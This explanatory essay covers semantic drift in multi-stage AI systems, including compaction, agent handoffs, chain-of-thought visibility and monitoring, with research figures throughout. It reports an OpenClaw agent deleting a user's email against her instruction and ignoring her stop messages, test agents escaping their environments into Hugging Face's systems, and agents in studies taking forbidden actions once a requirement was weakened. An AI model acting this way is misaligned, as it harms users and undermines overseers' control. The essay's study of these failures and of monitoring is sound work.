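# Detecting changes of meaning inside multi-stage AI processing

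## What happens between input and output

Many AI systems turn an input into an output through a series of steps. For example, one language model call may gather material for a request, a second may condense that material, and a third may act on the condensed version. Semantic drift is a change of meaning between input and output that builds up over one or more of these steps and that the task did not call for. The final output can still read well and often gives no sign of drift, so people who want to detect it examine the intermediate outputs.

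In February 2026 Summer Yue, who works on safety and alignment in Meta's superintelligence team, reported that the AI agent OpenClaw had deleted her email after she told it not to act without her approval. OpenClaw is an open-source program that lets a language model run commands and use services such as email on its user's behalf. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) reproduces her posts. She had asked the agent to check an inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to". Her screenshot shows the agent running a series of commands, including one with the comment "trash EVERYTHING in inbox older than Feb 15" that spared only what was on a keep list. Between 6:00 and 6:03 p.m. she wrote to it four times, first asking what it was doing and then telling it to stop. The agent continued, and she ran to the Mac mini that hosted it.

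The same arrangement had worked for weeks on a small test inbox, according to Goldman (2026) in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great*. Yue explained that her real inbox was "too huge and triggered compaction", and that the agent "lost my original instruction" during the compaction. Compaction replaces an agent's long history with a shorter version, usually a summary, so that the agent can keep working.

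That is the user's own diagnosis, and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records it as such. Neither Willison nor Goldman reproduces the summary that would settle the matter. Accounts differ even on the damage. Goldman writes that Yue lost her entire inbox, while the OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent*, whose text is labelled "AI generated", reports hundreds of deleted emails. The AI Incident Database reports only an attempt to delete. Compaction could explain the missing instruction, but the messages telling the agent to stop were new, and a summary of older conversation would not obviously remove them. Particle.news' *Meta AI Safety Director Says OpenClaw Agent Deleted Hundreds of Emails* mentions screenshots in which the agent later acknowledged breaking the instruction and apologised. The apology is weak evidence of what happened, because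 the agent wrote it after the event and Yue's protests may have put the instruction back into the model's context by then.

The diagnosis is still plausible because of how compaction works. A model can read only a limited amount of text in one request, called its context window. Docker's *Managing Context & Compaction*, which covers a different agent product, explains that the whole message history counts against that limit, including every tool call and its result. An agent that fetches mail from a very large inbox therefore fills the window. According to OpenClaw's *Context Window & Compaction* (2026), documentation from shortly before the incident, the program then summarises the older conversation, keeps the recent messages intact, and builds later requests from both. An instruction from the start of the session is in the older part, so if the summary leaves it out, the model's next request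 does not contain it.

Suppose Yue was right. The processing then ran through several stages, where a stage is one step that takes a text or state and produces another, usually in a single model call. In an early stage, the model read her instruction and fetched mail. In a later stage it summarized the history, and in the next it read the summary and chose a command. The summary crossed a handoff, the point where one stage's output becomes the next stage's input. An intermediate output is anything a process produces between its input and its final output that someone can record and inspect, such as the summary and the commands. A trace is the recorded sequence of inputs, intermediate outputs, tool calls and final output. On Yue's account, the meaning changed in the summary, before the deletions she noticed. The deletions may even have been a reasonable response to the text the model had by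 then.

### Three forms of multi-stage processing

**Agents in sequence.** A developer can divide a job among agents with separate roles. For example, one agent searches for sources, a second drafts a report from the first one's notes, and a third edits the draft. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) lists collaboration with other agents among the things current AI systems can do. The agents mostly pass each other ordinary text, so a person who has kept the notes can compare them with the draft, but later agents often can't. If the notes read "two of five trials found an effect" and the draft reads "trials found an effect", an editing agent that receives only the draft can't detect the change, and it will polish the sentence and pass it on.

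**One agent may work for hours**, calling a model repeatedly, with each call using the results of earlier ones. Goldman quotes the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis, whose agent did eight hours of work while he slept, reading a thousand pages and drafting three project plans. An observer can examine the agent's tool calls and their results, the compaction summaries, and sometimes notes that the agent writes to a file for later use. A tool call is a request from the model for a program to do something, such as search a mailbox or delete a message.

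How much a compaction summary can hold depends on the product. OpenClaw's *Compaction* describes the version of November 2026, not the one Yue used. In that version, with a context window of a million tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write), routine compaction starts at 750,000 tokens. The model call that writes the summary receives at most 160,000 characters of conversation, or about 40,000 tokens, which is roughly a twentieth of what may have accumulated. Half of that allowance goes to the newest messages, a quarter to the user's older messages (each cut to 2,000 characters), and a tenth to the oldest messages. Samples of everything else fill the remainder. The summary is limited by default to 16,000 characters.

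This later version has several safeguards relevant to a case like Yue's. It keeps a copy of the active human request through repeated compactions, checks the summary for pending requests, and appends verbatim quotations of recent user messages. OpenClaw still warns that when a summary fails its checks, older details and pending requests may drop out of the model's context. One anecdote can't show how often compaction loses an instruction in practice, which would take experiments to measure. Compaction changes only what the model receives on the next turn. The full conversation stays on disk, so someone who opens the trace afterwards can still find an instruction that the model no longer had.

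**A single model reasoning before it answers.** Many current models write out a chain of thought, the reasoning text that comes before the answer. The programmer Armin Ronacher points out that there is nothing exotic about it. The model writes into a scratchpad as part of its response, a special marker separates the scratchpad from the answer, and software routes the two to different places. Anthropic's *Thinking*, a guide for developers who use the company's Claude models, has a small example. A user asks for the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462, the largest number that divides both. The reasoning runs:

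- 1071 = 2 × 462 + 147
- 462 = 3 × 147 + 21
- 147 = 7 × 21 + 0

The answer is 21, the last remainder before zero. Each line takes its numbers from the line above, so this one model call contains handoffs. If the first line had given 174 instead of 147, the arithmetic in the later lines would have been correct but based on the wrong number.

The reasoning can be far longer than the answer. In a sample record in OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, a similar guide from mid-2026, 1,024 of the model's 1,186 output tokens are reasoning and the other 162 are the visible reply. Models can also reason between tool calls, so chains of thought appear throughout the work of a long-running agent.

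All three forms also produce activations, the numbers that a neural network computes internally while it processes a text. A model computes different numbers for "delete" after "suggest what you would" than after "go ahead and". Researchers try to infer from such differences how the model interpreted the word.

### Who can see what

An ordinary user normally sees the final output and, in many agent products, some of the tool calls. Yue's chat showed the commands as they ran, which is how she found out. Her screenshot does not show the summary. In the November version of OpenClaw, routine compaction still runs without a chat message unless the user turns notices on.

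| Intermediate output | Ordinary user | Developer using a company's hosted model | Company that runs the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text passed between agents | Rarely | Yes, in the developer's own system | Whatever passes through its service |
| Compaction summary | Rarely | Usually | Whatever passes through its service |
| Tool calls | Often, at least in part | Yes | Whatever passes through its service |
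| Chain of thought | A summary or nothing | A summary or nothing | Yes |
| Activations | No | No | Yes, if it records them |

The chain-of-thought row is surprising because users of these products don't see the raw reasoning, though many believe they do. Anthropic never returns it to customers. The text labeled as thinking is a summary written by a different model from the one that did the reasoning, and the lines of arithmetic above come from such a summary. On Anthropic's newer models, the field is empty unless the developer asks for the summary. OpenAI also withholds the raw reasoning and provides a summary only on request. According to Google's *Gemini thinking*, responses from Gemini models always include an encrypted record of the reasoning, and a readable summary is optional.

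Summarizing a model's reasoning adds another stage, and the meaning can change there as it can at any other. Anthropic states that its summaries preserve the key ideas, but customers cannot check this without the raw text. OpenAI shows one summary beside the model's answer to a question asking for the capital of France. The answer is a single sentence naming Paris. According to the summary, the model also considered adding a hint of the city's charm. Nothing in the answer reflects that thought, and a reader cannot tell whether the original reasoning contained it in those terms.

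Open-weight models are the exception because their developers publish the trained network, so anyone who runs one can read the raw chain of thought and record the activations. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* gives instructions for passing along the raw text from gpt-oss, the company's open-weight model, and notes that its hosted models do not offer this. Compaction can make readable text unreadable. When OpenClaw uses OpenAI's compaction service, the service returns retained messages and an encrypted checkpoint, which OpenClaw stores and sends with the next request.

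Privileged access does not always include activations. In July 2026, agents running a cybersecurity test at OpenAI escaped their closed test environments and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, spent six days investigating on site. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) recounts that their evidence was about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' written reasoning, plus a message board. They could not run the main model involved, and the word "activation" does not appear in METR's 91-page report.

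### Comparing texts and watching systems

Access to an intermediate output is of little use without a way to judge it. One recurring method for texts uses embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent texts. Texts with similar meanings have embeddings that lie close together, so a program can compare two texts by measuring the distance between their embeddings. The embeddings of "Suggest which emails to delete, and wait for approval" and "Choose which emails to delete" would probably be close, since the instructions share a subject and most of their words, but an agent that received only the second would not know to wait for approval.

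One text entails another when the truth of the first guarantees the truth of the second. "Yue asked for suggestions and forbade deletion without approval" entails "Yue asked for suggestions", but not the reverse. The direction of the test therefore matters, because a summary consisting of only the shorter sentence would contain nothing false but would omit the prohibition.

A monitor is a person or model that reads a system's outputs or reasoning to detect a problem. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that the monitor is now commonly a language model, which reviews an agent's tool calls and outputs, its chain of thought, or both. METR's *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026) describes such monitors in AI companies, outside organisations and governments. Monitoring can use activations too, though OpenAI's *What affects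 chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) acknowledges that the company has so far also relied on the chain of thought.

In Yue's case, a monitor that had her instruction could have compared each command with it and stopped the first deletion. A monitor that received only the compacted history would have lacked the instruction, as the agent did, and might have seen a plan to clear out old mail and commands that matched it.

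Yue could see the problem in the agent's commands only once it was already deleting. If her explanation is right, anyone who compared the summary with what she had written would have seen it sooner. The model's chain of thought might have said that no approval was needed, or might not have mentioned approval at all. Either way, it might not have been faithful, meaning that it might not have reported what actually produced the action. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) adds that several of the properties monitors depend on are weakening in the newest models. For this agent, and for any system that works in stages, which observations would have shown the change, and could anyone have trusted them?

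## When a change of meaning counts as drift

Semantic drift is a change of meaning that the task did not call for, so identifying it requires knowing a stage's instructions as well as its input and output. A permitted change is one that the instructions ask for, such as leaving out detail in a summary.

Suppose a medicine leaflet reads "Take one tablet twice a day with food. The tablets are white and oval." Leaving out the description of the tablets is a permitted change in a one-line summary but drift in a Spanish translation. The translation's reader expects everything that was in the original, and a patient might use the description to check that the pharmacy supplied the right medicine.

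Some tasks require the text to change while the meaning stays fixed. *Articulate but Wrong* (2026) reports on language models that convert programs from Python 2 to Python 3, where the new program should do exactly what the old one did. In Python 2, dividing the whole number 7 by 2 gives 3. In Python 3 the same line gives 3.5, so a model that copies it unchanged has changed the result. The models silently altered a program's behaviour in 39.7% of tests designed to trap them into changing the meaning, compared with 7.0% of tests where the code needed no real conversion.

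In a process with several stages, the user's request can conflict with the instructions for a particular stage. For example, an instruction to shorten an agent's history allows that stage to drop details, even if the user's request depends on them. Summer Yue had told the agent that deleted her email to wait for her approval. If her explanation is right, the summary of the agent's history left out that order. The model call that wrote the summary may have followed its own instruction well enough, but the process as a whole still drifted. The user's request is therefore the standard for judging the whole process, and a stage's instructions are the standard for judging that stage.

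### Five relations between an output and its source

Entailment gives a more exact description of what changed. In *Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Cao and Dou (2026) pass single claims through a chain of five model calls and check whether each output entails the original claim and whether the original claim entails the output.

| Relation | Output | Does the output entail the source? | Does the source entail the output? |
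|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalent | On Monday the clinic tested 40 adults. | Yes | Yes |
| Expanded | The clinic tested 40 adults for diabetes on Monday. | Yes | No |
| Contracted | The clinic tested some adults on Monday. | No | Yes |
| Contradicted | The clinic tested nobody on Monday. | No | No |
| Lost | The clinic invited 40 adults to take a test. | No | No |

The last two rows have the same answers, but only the contradiction is incompatible with the source. In the other row, both statements could be true, since the clinic could have invited 40 adults and also tested 40. Cao and Dou's program, which estimates the relations automatically, therefore checks for contradiction first.

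Whether any of the five counts as drift depends on the instructions. An instruction to shorten permits contraction, an instruction to add background permits expansion, and an instruction to correct errors permits contradiction. An instruction to translate permits only equivalence. Real instructions are often less clear. Cao and Dou told every model in their chain to write "a concise verified summary", but gave them nothing to verify the claim against. "Concise" permits contraction, but "verified" could mean that the model should correct a doubtful claim. If so, some of the contradictions they count may be attempts to do the task.

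Counting or comparing words does not reveal the relation either. *LGMT* (2026), which tests how reliably language models reason, has an example in which "car" becomes "vehicle". "My car has four wheels" entails "I own a car", but "My vehicle has four wheels" does not, since the vehicle could be a quad bike. The broader word makes this statement weaker, but it makes "All cars need insurance" stronger, because the statement then covers quad bikes too.

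### Hedges, rules and numbers

Deleting a word can strengthen a claim. If a summary turns "The drug may cause drowsiness" into "The drug causes drowsiness", the change looks like ordinary condensing because the output is shorter. But on the usual reading, the output entails the source and the source doesn't entail the output, so an instruction to shorten the text doesn't cover the change. A workable test for a summary is whether the source entails every statement in it.

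Language models often fail this test in at least one setting. Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *EAIR*, simulated an office in which a finance manager voices tentative support for a customer discount without formally approving it. Agents then turn the discussion into summaries, records, a forecast and an email to the customer. Of 146 first summaries, 137 dropped the manager's hedge. Details of the scope changed far less often, in at most 3.3% of cases at any handoff. The figures come from one invented scenario and were judged by a language model, which had to support each verdict with a quotation. In an illustration from the same paper, "probably acceptable if X and Y" becomes "Legal is comfortable" and then "Legal approved", a decision that nobody made.

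When a rule becomes a description, the change is harder to classify, because entailment holds between statements and an order is neither true nor false. An evaluator can avoid this problem by restating the order as a statement about what is allowed. For example, "Do not send this before security approves it" becomes "The sender may not send this before security approves it". The evaluator can then check whether an output preserves, weakens or contradicts that statement.

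*When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which agents keep mentioning a requirement but stop treating it as binding. A reviewing agent notes that a document needs security approval before it is shared and that the approval is missing. The handoff still mentions the approval but describes it as a formality that should not hold up the deadline. The next agent acknowledges that the approval is missing and asks to send the document anyway. The output would still pass a check for whether it mentions the approval.

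Sun and colleagues then measured the effect in 1,296 runs in which the reviewer had correctly spotted the problem. Agents that received the requirement unchanged never chose a forbidden action. When the handoff left the requirement for someone else to deal with later, it was no longer binding in 76.7% of runs, and the next agent chose a forbidden action in 60.8%. In a follow-up test on damaged handoffs, restoring only the label that marked the problem as a reason to stop cut forbidden actions from 81.2% to zero. Restoring only the statement of what was missing left them at 73.4%. The acting agents had instructions to treat explicit stops as binding and caveats as non-binding, which accounts for part of that gap. Even so, the result shows that a handoff can convey the facts without conveying what they require the next agent to do.

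A correct number attached to the wrong item is an easier case. If a source gives emissions of 40 tonnes for the northern plant and 70 for the southern, and the output gives 70 for the northern plant, the output contradicts the source even though all its words and figures appear there. Hardly any task would call for such a swap. *AgentAsk* (2025) calls such errors "referential drift" and traces them to pronouns, variable names and record keys that one agent passes on without saying what they refer to, and that later agents attach to different things.

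### Findings about one group, stated of everyone

The most detailed evidence on widened claims comes from Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, a study in the journal Royal Society Open Science. They collected 4,900 summaries from ten language models. The sources were 200 abstracts, half from general science journals and half from medical ones, and 100 full medical articles. They looked for three ways in which a summary can make a result broader than its source:

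- It drops the quantity or the group, so that a result about particular participants becomes a "generic", an unquantified statement about a whole category, such as "parental warmth is protective".
- It moves from the past tense to the present, so that what happened in one sample becomes what happens.
- It turns a finding into a recommendation.

One source reported that the diabetes drug dulaglutide, at two specified weekly doses, improved blood sugar control more than a placebo did over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. A summary by Meta's model LLaMA 3.3 70B described the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients, but omitted the doses, the comparison with a placebo and the 26-week period.

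Across all the abstracts, the summaries had twice the odds of containing one of these broad conclusions as the abstracts themselves. The models differed greatly, and asking them to avoid inaccuracies mostly made broad conclusions more common. The table shows how many of 100 medical abstracts and their summaries contained a broad conclusion. Twenty of the original abstracts did.

| Model | Plain request for a summary | Request to avoid inaccuracies |
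|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34 | 46 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 56 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |

Peters and Chin-Yee subtracted the original 20 from counts like these to get their headline figure, that three models overgeneralised in 26–73% of cases. They found no significant difference between the abstracts and any Claude model's summaries. They also compared 600 model summaries of the full articles with expert summaries written for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. The odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times higher in the models' summaries than in the experts'.

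Peters and Chin-Yee tested the newest of these models in March 2025, and newer models have since overtaken them. The rates also call for caution because the count gives so much weight to tense. In the breakdown for the four older models, the number of summaries that introduced a broad conclusion equals the number that moved from past to present tense, under every prompt. Many of those summaries also dropped a quantity or a group. Others may have changed little more than "did not result in" to "does not increase", which some readers would consider a change of style.

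People also widen claims, as in some of the study's press coverage. Live Science reported in *AI chatbots oversimplify scientific studies and gloss over critical details* that versions of ChatGPT, Llama and DeepSeek were five times more likely than human experts to oversimplify, "in an analysis of 4,900 summaries". The comparison with experts used only the 600 article summaries and included no Llama model.

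### Slant, and errors that disappear

A neutral report can turn into criticism without any false sentences. Suppose an inspection report lists nine things a school does well and one it does badly, and the output describes only the failing. The source entails everything in the output, as it would for a fair summary, so both count as contraction. A checker can tell them apart by looking at the instruction, because someone who asks for a summary of an inspection expects it to preserve the balance of the findings, while someone who asks for a list of problems does not. Added words can also introduce slant. "The repair took eight months" and "The repair dragged on for eight months" give the same duration, but the second also implies that the work was too slow.

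In *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied a change of slant as three agents turned a technical product report into an advertisement. Only the engineer agent saw the report. The designer worked from the engineer's account, and the product manager polished the designer's draft. A language model compared the advertisement with the report on a scale from 1 (full agreement) to 10 (fabrication). Across five products, average scores ranged from 5.67 to 7.33. Of the 61 changes the researchers classified, 32 were omissions, 24 exaggerations, 3 misrepresentations and 2 fabrications.

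The counts, including the 61, overstate drift by an unknown amount because they combine permitted and unpermitted changes. The scale gives 2 or 3 points for turning "fast chip" into "extremely fast", a kind of change advertisers are hired to make. It gives 4 to 6 for describing a product as ready for the beach when its waterproofing holds only in a pool. No client could reasonably want that, and a buyer might ruin the product.

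The remaining hard case is a chain that goes wrong in the middle but ends with the right answer. Suppose an early stage copies a dose of 15 mg as 50 mg, and a later stage looks up the leaflet and writes 15 mg. The meaning has drifted between the early stage's input and output, but not between the original input and the final output. An evaluator therefore has to state which two texts they are comparing.

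Ma and colleagues found signs of drift in 96 of their 150 runs of the discount scenario. In 60 of those 96, the workflow stopped the error before it reached the customer, most often when the sales agent decided whether to send the email. They record these runs as intermediate faults caught by a later step, not as failures of the whole workflow. Sun and colleagues found a milder version: after light summarising, a quarter of the handoffs had weakened the requirement, yet no agent chose a forbidden action. An evaluator who scored only the final outcomes would have rated those handoffs as perfect. It also matters whether a later stage corrected the error by checking the source or avoided it by chance, because an error avoided by chance may get through on the next run.

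### Hallucination and other uses of "drift"

Cao and Dou define hallucination as content that a model generates without reliable supporting evidence. The test for hallucination compares a claim with the evidence, whereas the test for drift compares an output with its source and the task. An output can therefore have one problem without the other. Ma and colleagues describe an agent that invents a figure, which a second agent then repeats word for word with its attribution and hedges intact. The figure is a hallucination but not drift, because the handoff did not change it. Conversely, a summary that changes "may reduce" to "reduces" has drifted from its source, even if later trials show that the drug does reduce the symptom.

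Drift and hallucination overlap when a stage adds an invented detail to a text it should have preserved. The terms also overlap in usage, since Peters and Chin-Yee describe overgeneralisation as a subtle form of "hallucination".

The term "semantic drift" comes from linguistics, where it means a change over time in what a word means. For example, "awful" once meant "inspiring awe" and now means "very bad". In a chain of model calls, the text changes instead, while words keep their ordinary meanings.

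Engineers who run prediction systems also use "drift" to mean a change in incoming data. A fraud detector trained on purchases from 2020 will make more mistakes in 2026 because people shop differently. This can happen without any fault in how the detector processes each purchase, and only a comparison of new purchases with old ones would reveal the cause.

Goal drift concerns what an agent does. *Technical Report* (2025), an evaluation of language model agents, defines it as the tendency to deviate over time from the goal in the original instructions. An agent can abandon a goal while the instruction remains unchanged in its context, so goal drift can occur without any text changing meaning. But semantic drift can cause goal drift if a summary leaves the goal out, and agents can also pick up goal drift from one another. In a simulated stock-trading task in *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), recent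 agents under pressure mostly kept to their goal of maximising profit. When they continued from the records of weaker agents that had strayed from the goal, they often strayed too.

Three other uses are closer in subject and easier to confuse with semantic drift:

- *Towards Trajectory-Level Alignment* uses "intent drift" for a long dialogue that gradually departs from what the user wants although each reply looks correct. The comparison is with the user's aim, which may never have appeared in full in any text.
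- *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) measures how much a model's answers to the same prompt vary. Two answers can differ in wording and agree in meaning, and both can be faithful to the source.
- *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) is about training that rewards a model for answers a program can check. During such training a model's language can move away from the language people write, and the paper measures the distance between the two as probability distributions.

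### Does meaning depend on the reader?

A serious objection is that a text has no fixed meaning to drift from if readers understand it differently. A summary can then preserve the meaning for one reader and change it for another. In *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2025) found evidence of such differences when they compared how laypeople, scientists and language models interpret generics such as "statins reduce cardiovascular events". A writer who condenses a trial into that sentence may therefore have widened the claim for one audience and not for another.

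Formal definitions do not escape the problem. Huang and colleagues write φ(m₀) for the intended meaning of the first message in a chain, and φ̂(m_K) for the meaning that the last agent takes from the last message, given what that agent has seen before. Drift is present when a measure of the difference between these is greater than zero:

D(φ(m₀), φ̂(m_K)) > 0

The hat marks one agent's interpretation. The plain φ stands for a correct interpretation, and the formula takes for granted that there is one.

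The usual view is that the task and its user determine which changes of meaning count as drift. Huang and colleagues allow φ to come from the task, and Peters and Chin-Yee similarly use the source text as their standard. They argue that someone who asks only for a summary has asked for the source's conclusions, at the source's breadth. They do not claim that every broad conclusion is false or useless, and they accept that generics can make science easier to follow. Maxwell and Berenzweig's "Purpose Fidelity" measure similarly assesses whether an output still serves the original intent.

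Grawitch, in *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, replies to Peters and Chin-Yee that what counts as a mistake depends on what one thinks summaries are for. This is right, and it supports the definition more than it weakens it. A doctor choosing a dose needs the 26 weeks and the comparison with a placebo, but a teenager who wants to know what dulaglutide is does not. The same sentence can therefore be drift in the doctor's summary and a permitted change in the teenager's, just as an omission can be acceptable in a summary and wrong in a translation.

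The reply works only as far as we know the user's purpose. Someone who types "summarise this" has not said who the summary is for, so two careful judges could disagree about the statins sentence and have no way to settle it. Such disagreements are mostly about generics, tone and emphasis. They rarely arise when a number is swapped or an order to wait becomes permission to proceed, because no plausible reader would accept those changes. In doubtful cases, an evaluator can write down who will read the output and what they will use it for before comparing texts. If judges still disagree, they can then tell whether they disagree about the text or the task.

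## How changes of meaning accumulate

Suppose a clerk's record shows one of four decisions on an expense claim, all equally likely: approved, approved up to a limit, refused, or refused until a receipt arrives. A first model call summarises the record as "approved" or "refused", and a second writes a letter to the claimant from the summary alone. If the second call writes "approved up to a limit", it is guessing, and half of such guesses would be wrong.

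A theorem of information theory, the data-processing inequality, makes this general. Call the source X, the first stage's output Y and the second stage's output Z. The mutual information I(X;Y) measures, in bits, how much knowing Y reduces uncertainty about X. Identifying one of four equally likely decisions takes two yes-or-no questions, so the record holds 2 bits about the decision and the summary keeps 1. If the second stage sees only Y, then

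I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y)

and the letter cannot carry more than 1 bit either. The proof is short. There are two ways to split what Y and Z together reveal about X:

I(X;Y) + I(X;Z|Y) = I(X;Z) + I(X;Y|Z)

The bar means "for someone who already knows". Z is produced from Y alone, so it adds no information about X for someone who already knows Y, and the second term on the left is zero. The last term on the right can't be negative, so I(X;Z) can't exceed I(X;Y). The same holds at every later handoff, so a chain of this kind can't regain information it has lost about its source.

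A stage can change a text's meaning without losing information. If it always swapped "approved" and "refused", a reader who knew about the swap could undo it, but every claimant would get the wrong letter. The inequality also gives no rate of loss, since a stage that copies its input exactly loses nothing. A later text can even be more accurate than an earlier one. A model that reads "the Eifel Tower in Pariss" will probably correct both words, but any reader with the same background knowledge could have done that from the misspelt text.

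The condition fails when a later stage can reread the source. If the call that writes the letter can open the clerk's record, the letter can be right even when the summary is useless. Huang and colleagues studied chains without that access, in which agents see only their predecessors' outputs. They list semantic drift in such chains as Risk 4.3 in a catalogue of 15 and attribute it to the system's structure, whereas many of the other risks come from agents' incentives or group pressure. They tested this in the advertising pipeline described earlier, where three stages were enough to produce large changes.

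### A hundred translations

Translation is a convenient test because it should preserve meaning. In *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) had small open-weight models translate English texts into another language and back up to 100 times, with each translation starting from the previous one.

One news item was repeatedly translated into Thai and back. In the original, a lorry driver was fined after slabs fell off his vehicle and wrote off a passing car worth £50,000. After ten loops, a bus had been fined $50,000. After fifty, the bus was receiving $50,000 in compensation because a rock had hit it. After a hundred, the compensation went to a small car, and the story included an explosion. The figure 50,000 remained throughout, but it changed from the value of a car to a fine and then to a payout.

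To measure the loss, Mohamed and colleagues split each output into single facts and had another model check them against the original. On the news items, accuracy fell about five times as fast through Thai as through French. They suggest this was because the models had seen less Thai in training. When each loop passed through four other languages, only about 5% of the facts in the output still matched the original after ten loops, and 4% after a hundred. Nearly all the loss came in the first ten loops because few accurate facts remained after that.

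Accuracy also depended on temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a language model chooses each word. With the temperature close to zero, accuracy in the French chains dropped slightly over the first two loops and then held steady. At the highest temperature tested, it kept falling. Perhaps the low-temperature texts had reached a wording that the model could translate into French and back without changing it. This result suggests that distortion can stop even in a chain that never returns to its source, although Mohamed and colleagues call distortion unavoidable.

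The models had seven to nine billion parameters, so they are far weaker than current ones. Hardly anyone needs a text translated a hundred times, and repeated editing of a document is a more realistic case.

### Twenty edits to one document

In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) built a test, DELEGATE-52, around edits that a second instruction can reverse. In one case, a model splits a charity's accounts into files by type of expense, then merges the files back into one in date order. A perfect model would end with the original document, so the researchers could measure the damage without writing a correct answer for every edit.

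The test covers 52 kinds of professional document, including accounts, recipes, subtitles, music notation and program code. Each run has ten such round trips, or 20 interactions. Every interaction is a separate session in which the model receives the current files and some related documents it doesn't need. The model never receives the original after the first session, so the condition for the data-processing inequality holds.

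The researchers wrote a separate scoring program for each kind of document, because general measures of similarity missed many small but important changes. The recipe scorer, for example, compares ingredients, steps and tips. Changing 200 g of butter to 800 g lowers the score sharply, but rewriting 200 g as 0.2 kg has no effect.

All 19 models damaged the documents, losing half of the content on average by the end. The three best models lost about a quarter. The table shows the scores of six models, where 100 is a perfect reconstruction. The last column shows what the score would be if every round trip did the same proportional damage as the first.

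| Model | After 2 interactions | After 20 interactions | After 20, at a constant rate of loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 80.9 | 72 |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 94.2 | 73.1 | 55 |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3 | 71.5 | 56 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1 | 64.1 | 39 |
| GPT 5 | 91.5 | 48.3 | 41 |
| GPT 4o | 45.6 | 14.7 | below 1 |

A short test would have missed some of the differences between models. GPT 5 and Kimi K2.5 scored almost the same after one round trip but were nearly 16 points apart after ten. The type of document also mattered. Laban and colleagues call a model ready for a domain if it scores at least 98 after 20 interactions. Python code was the only domain where most models qualified (17 of 19). Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model overall, qualified in 11 of the 52 domains.

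Longer documents degraded more, and the effect grew with each edit. An extra 1,000 tokens lowered GPT 5.4's score by about 0.7 points after 2 interactions and 3.6 points after 20. Weaker models mostly deleted content, whereas the strongest models mostly kept it but introduced errors. These errors are harder to notice than deletions because nothing appears to be missing.

When Laban and colleagues let four GPT models read files, write files and run code, the models ended about 6 points lower on average than they did without these tools, though GPT 5.4 lost only 3. A program can move a line of text without retyping it, but the models still rewrote files themselves more often than they edited them with code. They also had to read two to five times as much text when they used tools.

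Microsoft's later note, *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*, says that the test did not measure task success or user satisfaction. It also says that the test used a simple tool setup, while real products can add checks, specialised tools and human review. These limits are fair, but the note gives no figures for such products, so it doesn't show how much of the damage they prevent. Newer models have also replaced the ones in the test, and progress had been quick, with final scores rising from 14.7 for GPT 4o to 71.5 for GPT 5.4, 16 months later. The scores have therefore probably dated more than the pattern of accumulation.

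### Why the loss slows down

Gemini 3.1 Pro kept 96.8% after its first round trip. If each later trip had kept the same share of what remained, ten trips would have left 0.968¹⁰, or about 72%. The measured score was 80.9%, and every other model in the table also scored higher than its projection. The models never saw the original again, so they cannot have used it to recover what they had lost.

Part of the answer is that averages hide differences between documents. Suppose a model preserves one document perfectly and loses 6.4% of what remains of another on each trip. The average after one trip is 96.8%, as for Gemini, but after ten it is about 76%, because the first document is still intact and the second loses a smaller amount each time.

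Losses in the real runs were very uneven. Laban and colleagues counted a critical failure whenever a single round trip lowered the score by at least 10 points. Such failures caused 86% of Gemini's total loss, yet 62% of its runs had none. A typical Gemini user would therefore see a document come through several trips almost intact and then perhaps lose a large part of its content at once, rather than lose 2 or 3% on each trip.

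Repetition is probably another cause. Most sets of documents had fewer than ten possible edits, so the test cycled through them and began repeating after five or more round trips. If splitting the accounts has removed the notes beside each payment, splitting them again can't remove those notes again. The timing of the losses is consistent with this explanation. Gemini lost 2–3% of what remained on each of the first six trips but only 3 points in total over the last four. Claude 4.6 Opus lost roughly 4–6% on each of the first five trips and 1–2% on each of the last five. Laban and colleagues also found that runs that repeated a single edit did less damage than runs that rotated through several.

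A third possibility applies mainly to the weaker models. Because they delete content, their documents get shorter, and shorter documents are easier to edit without mistakes.

No model's score levelled off in runs of 100 interactions, which only repeated existing edits. GPT 5.4's score fell from 72.9 after 20 interactions to 58.7 after 100. If repetition explains much of the slowdown, someone who keeps asking for new kinds of edit should expect a final score closer to the constant-rate projection than to the measured one.

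### When later stages correct earlier ones

A later stage can also remove errors, especially if it has more to work from than the previous output. In *Hallucination Cascade* (Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues, 2026), chains of two or three agents wrote about topics such as photosynthesis and the Roman Empire. Every agent received the original prompt and all the earlier answers. The agents could also draw on their training, which mattered more here because the prompt did not contain the facts.

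In the three-agent chains, the average hallucination score fell from 0.422 for the first agent to 0.272 for the last, on a scale from 0 (best) to 1 (worst). Factual accuracy also fell, from 0.789 to 0.769. Both can fall if agents remove true statements along with doubtful ones. Jamshidi and colleagues followed individual claims from one agent to the next and found that agents corrected 35%, weakened 19%, deleted 11%, made 7% worse, and spoiled or needlessly removed another 4% that had been correct.

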